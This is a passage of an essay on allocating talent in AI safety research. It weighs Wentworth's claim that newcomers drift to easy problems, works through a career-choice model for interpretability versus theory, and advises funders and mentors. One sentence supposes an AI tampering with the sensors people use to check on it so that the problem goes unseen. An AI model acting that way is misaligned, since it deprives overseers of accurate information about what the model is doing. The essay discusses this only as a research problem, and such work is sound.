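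This is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. But as Wentworth acknowledges, it would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones. Alice would also leave if her problem were impossible, or if nobody had yet formulated it well enough to study. The selection argument is therefore a reason to suspect that too few people work on hard problems, but we can't use it to estimate how large the shortage is.

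Wentworth adds that the leaders of AI companies favour whichever account of the risk lets them keep building. This would help explain why more than 500 people work on adjusting models through training, although companies would do much of that work anyway to improve their products.

Wentworth's next premise is psychological. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nobody would see anything wrong. She wonders whether the problem can be solved without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, for example by saying that the easier version is a useful step or that near-term AIs will solve the rest. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Wentworth treats these reasons as rationalisations without testing whether they are true, and sometimes an easier version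 is a useful step.

Finally, he blames recruitment. In his experience, people need roughly the skills of a physics postdoc to make progress on the hard problems, while student effective altruism groups have mostly recruited typical science and engineering undergraduates. He suggests recruiting physicists and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field. Critics disagreed, saying that a typical MATS participant is now a physics PhD or a technical professional. If people with that training still choose tractable problems, lack of skill can't be the main explanation.

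Other critics defended tractable work. Mathematicians and engineers routinely add a simplifying assumption or solve an easier case first, then use what they learn on the full problem. One commenter argued that before researchers can work on a complaint such as "we don't know what is going on inside these networks", they have to turn it into a well-defined problem, such as how to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Work on current systems may also help with later ones if people use near-term AIs to supervise their successors.

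The same commenter thought that theory can go just as far astray. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so many of them must be wrong, and without experiments to correct them they can spend years on an irrelevant problem. The commenter guessed that decision theory once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, which now looks like too much. They also recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first alignment organisations, chose decision theory around 2012 partly because it was the easiest to hire for among several problems its leaders considered necessary. This is one person's recollection, and they asked for corrections to the 30% figure. If the recollection is accurate, theorists also chose what to work on partly for convenience.

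The disagreement depends largely on whether people drop tractable work when it stops helping with harder problems. Encouragingly, Google DeepMind's team cut back on sparse autoencoders after poor results. But the *Shallow review* lists 44 publications on them for the same year, more than for any other interpretability agenda, and estimates that 50 to 100 people work on them. Some of those papers must have been under way before the bad results appeared, but the method was easy to write papers about, and many researchers carried on. Wentworth seems right that easy problems attract too many people, though his critics also seem right that experiments reveal mistakes theorists might not notice for years.

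### How does automation change fit?

AI is changing which skills make someone a good fit. Some teams at the leading companies told MATS Research that the way they worked had completely changed within three years, and that they now let AI agents build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and to put more value on research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth studying.

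Suppose a researcher's output is her judgement multiplied by how fast she can run experiments, and an average researcher scores 1 on both. An iterator scores 3 for speed and 1 for judgement, and a connector scores the reverse, so each produces three times the average. If AI raises everyone's speed to 10, the connector produces 30, still three times the average, while the iterator produces 10, the same as the average researcher. The iterator's fit has fallen from 3 to 1 even though she produces more than before.

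Real iterators would lose less than this, because they often have good judgement too and skilled people use AI tools better. Their judgement comes partly from running hundreds of experiments and learning what tends to work, but newcomers may find fewer junior jobs in which to develop it.

Automation also affects how crowded an agenda is. If AI systems on their own did the work of another 600 interpretability researchers, the marginal value of a person there would halve under the logarithmic rule. If AI instead made every person m times as productive, the total value would be

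w log(m × n) = w log m + w log n

and one more average person would add exactly as much as before, because the term containing m doesn't depend on n. So it matters a lot whether AI systems work as tools or as additional researchers.

This doesn't mean that experimentalists should all move to theory, because proving a theorem that somebody else has stated is also execution, and AI can take that over too. Fit should hold up best for people who can choose good questions, whether they answer them with proofs or with experiments.

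### An experimentalist's choice

Suppose an experimentalist has spent two years running tests on language models. She has an offer from an interpretability team, and a funder would pay her to work on theory instead. She makes these assumptions, having already reduced her guesses to allow for error:

- There are 600 people in interpretability and 32 in theory, and the logarithmic rule holds.
- Doubling the number of theorists would add a fifth as much value as doubling the number of interpretability researchers, so theory's relative weight is 0.2.
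- She would be 1.5 times as productive as the average interpretability researcher.
- She has a 30% chance of being as good as the average theorist and a 70% chance of contributing nothing to theory.

If one more average interpretability researcher adds 1 unit of value a year, one more average theorist adds (600 ÷ 32) × 0.2 = 3.75 units. The experimentalist can expect to add 1.5 units a year in interpretability and 0.3 × 3.75, or about 1.1, in theory. If she had to choose one permanently, she should take the interpretability job.

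The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Theory's relative weight is 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Theory's relative weight is 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Her chance of succeeding in theory is 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Value grows with the square root of headcount | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 384 people in interpretability, 73 in theory | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 934 people in interpretability, 14 in theory | 1.5 | 4.0 |
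| The interpretability team has a strong second candidate | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| AI adds the work of 600 interpretability researchers | 0.8 | 1.1 |

In the second-to-last row, another candidate would produce 1.2 units in the job if she declines it, or 0.6 somewhere else if she accepts. Accepting therefore adds 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.9 units.

Five of the eight changes reverse the decision, and none of them is far-fetched. The value of theory ranges from 0.3 to 4.0 depending on the headcounts, which matter as much as any other input. She could narrow that range in a few days by listing the people who actually work on the problems she has in mind. She can't do much to reduce her uncertainty about how fast returns diminish.

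Trying theory first may be better than committing to either. Suppose she works on it for half a year and can then tell with 80% accuracy whether she can contribute. She stays if the signs are good and otherwise returns to interpretability. Over five years she can expect to add 8.8 units, compared with 7.5 if she takes the interpretability job immediately. The trial gives her a chance at 3.75 units a year, and if she returns to interpretability, it will have delayed that work by only six months.

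The trial has to be right at least 63% of the time to be worthwhile over five years, and it might not be that accurate. Some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. yams and colleagues also found that connectors often take a long time to produce anything useful, so she might quit just before her ideas came together. If theory's relative weight is only 0.1, or if value grows with the square root of headcount, she should choose interpretability even after a good result, so the trial isn't worth doing.

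### What funders, mentors and hiring managers can do

The experimentalist's trial depends on her having a job to return to. She can't arrange that alone, but a funder could pay the interpretability team to keep her job open for six months. On the figures above, the trial is worth 1.3 units, or almost a year of her work in interpretability, so funding such trials could be a good use of money even if most people went back to their old jobs.

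Funders can also spread risk across people. If they support ten people who each have an independent 30% chance of contributing to theory, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. To tell honest failure from idleness, they could pay for a few months at a time and ask an experienced theorist to discuss the work with each person. Funders would learn more from these discussions than from counting papers.

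In 2024, funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. This may be reasonable for each grant, since most new agendas are probably worse. But if every funder does the same, the field will become more concentrated. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, so its preferences strongly affect which agendas exist. It also reports that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, and that they miss promising opportunities because they lack time. Hiring another grantmaker who understands a neglected area might therefore help that area more than setting aside extra money for it.

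An easier step would be to publish better headcounts. Funders know whom they support and who has applied, so a few of them could jointly report every six months how many people work on each agenda and how many are about to join. Researchers could then avoid moving to an agenda just as it fills up.

Mentors see how newcomers work over several months. The employers MATS Research interviewed learned little from ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students, but they relied heavily on assessments from alignment researchers they knew. MATS Research recommends a standard evaluation that covers research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help with hiring, but it would mostly measure general ability. To learn which kind of research suits someone, a mentor could give them a short experimental project and a short theoretical one, and compare their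 performance on each with that of other beginners.

More mentors would help every agenda, and a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. A manager who makes six junior researchers 25% more productive adds the output of one and a half junior researchers. An experienced iterator who expects AI to take over much of her work might consider this role, especially if she already enjoys helping colleagues.

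Hiring managers and fellowship programmes reject many people who would do well. Structured interviews correlate 0.42 with later performance. If a programme's assessments are equally predictive and it admits 3% of applicants, it will admit only about one in six of those who would perform in the top 3%. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of poor fit, but applicants may not realise this and may leave the field. Programmes could tell rejected applicants when they met the standard, arrange for near misses to go straight to interviews elsewhere, and share their details with other employers if they agree.

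Some organisations also suggested four-week trials, which would let them observe four to five times as many people as in a normal fellowship. Others wanted longer trials to see who can work independently. Both make sense, since a month may be enough to judge how well someone carries out experiments but not whether they can develop their own agenda. Programmes could use short trials for iterators and longer ones for people who might become connectors.

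When making the offer, a hiring manager could also tell her how close the decision was. If there is a strong second candidate for the interpretability job, theory is the better choice for the experimentalist.
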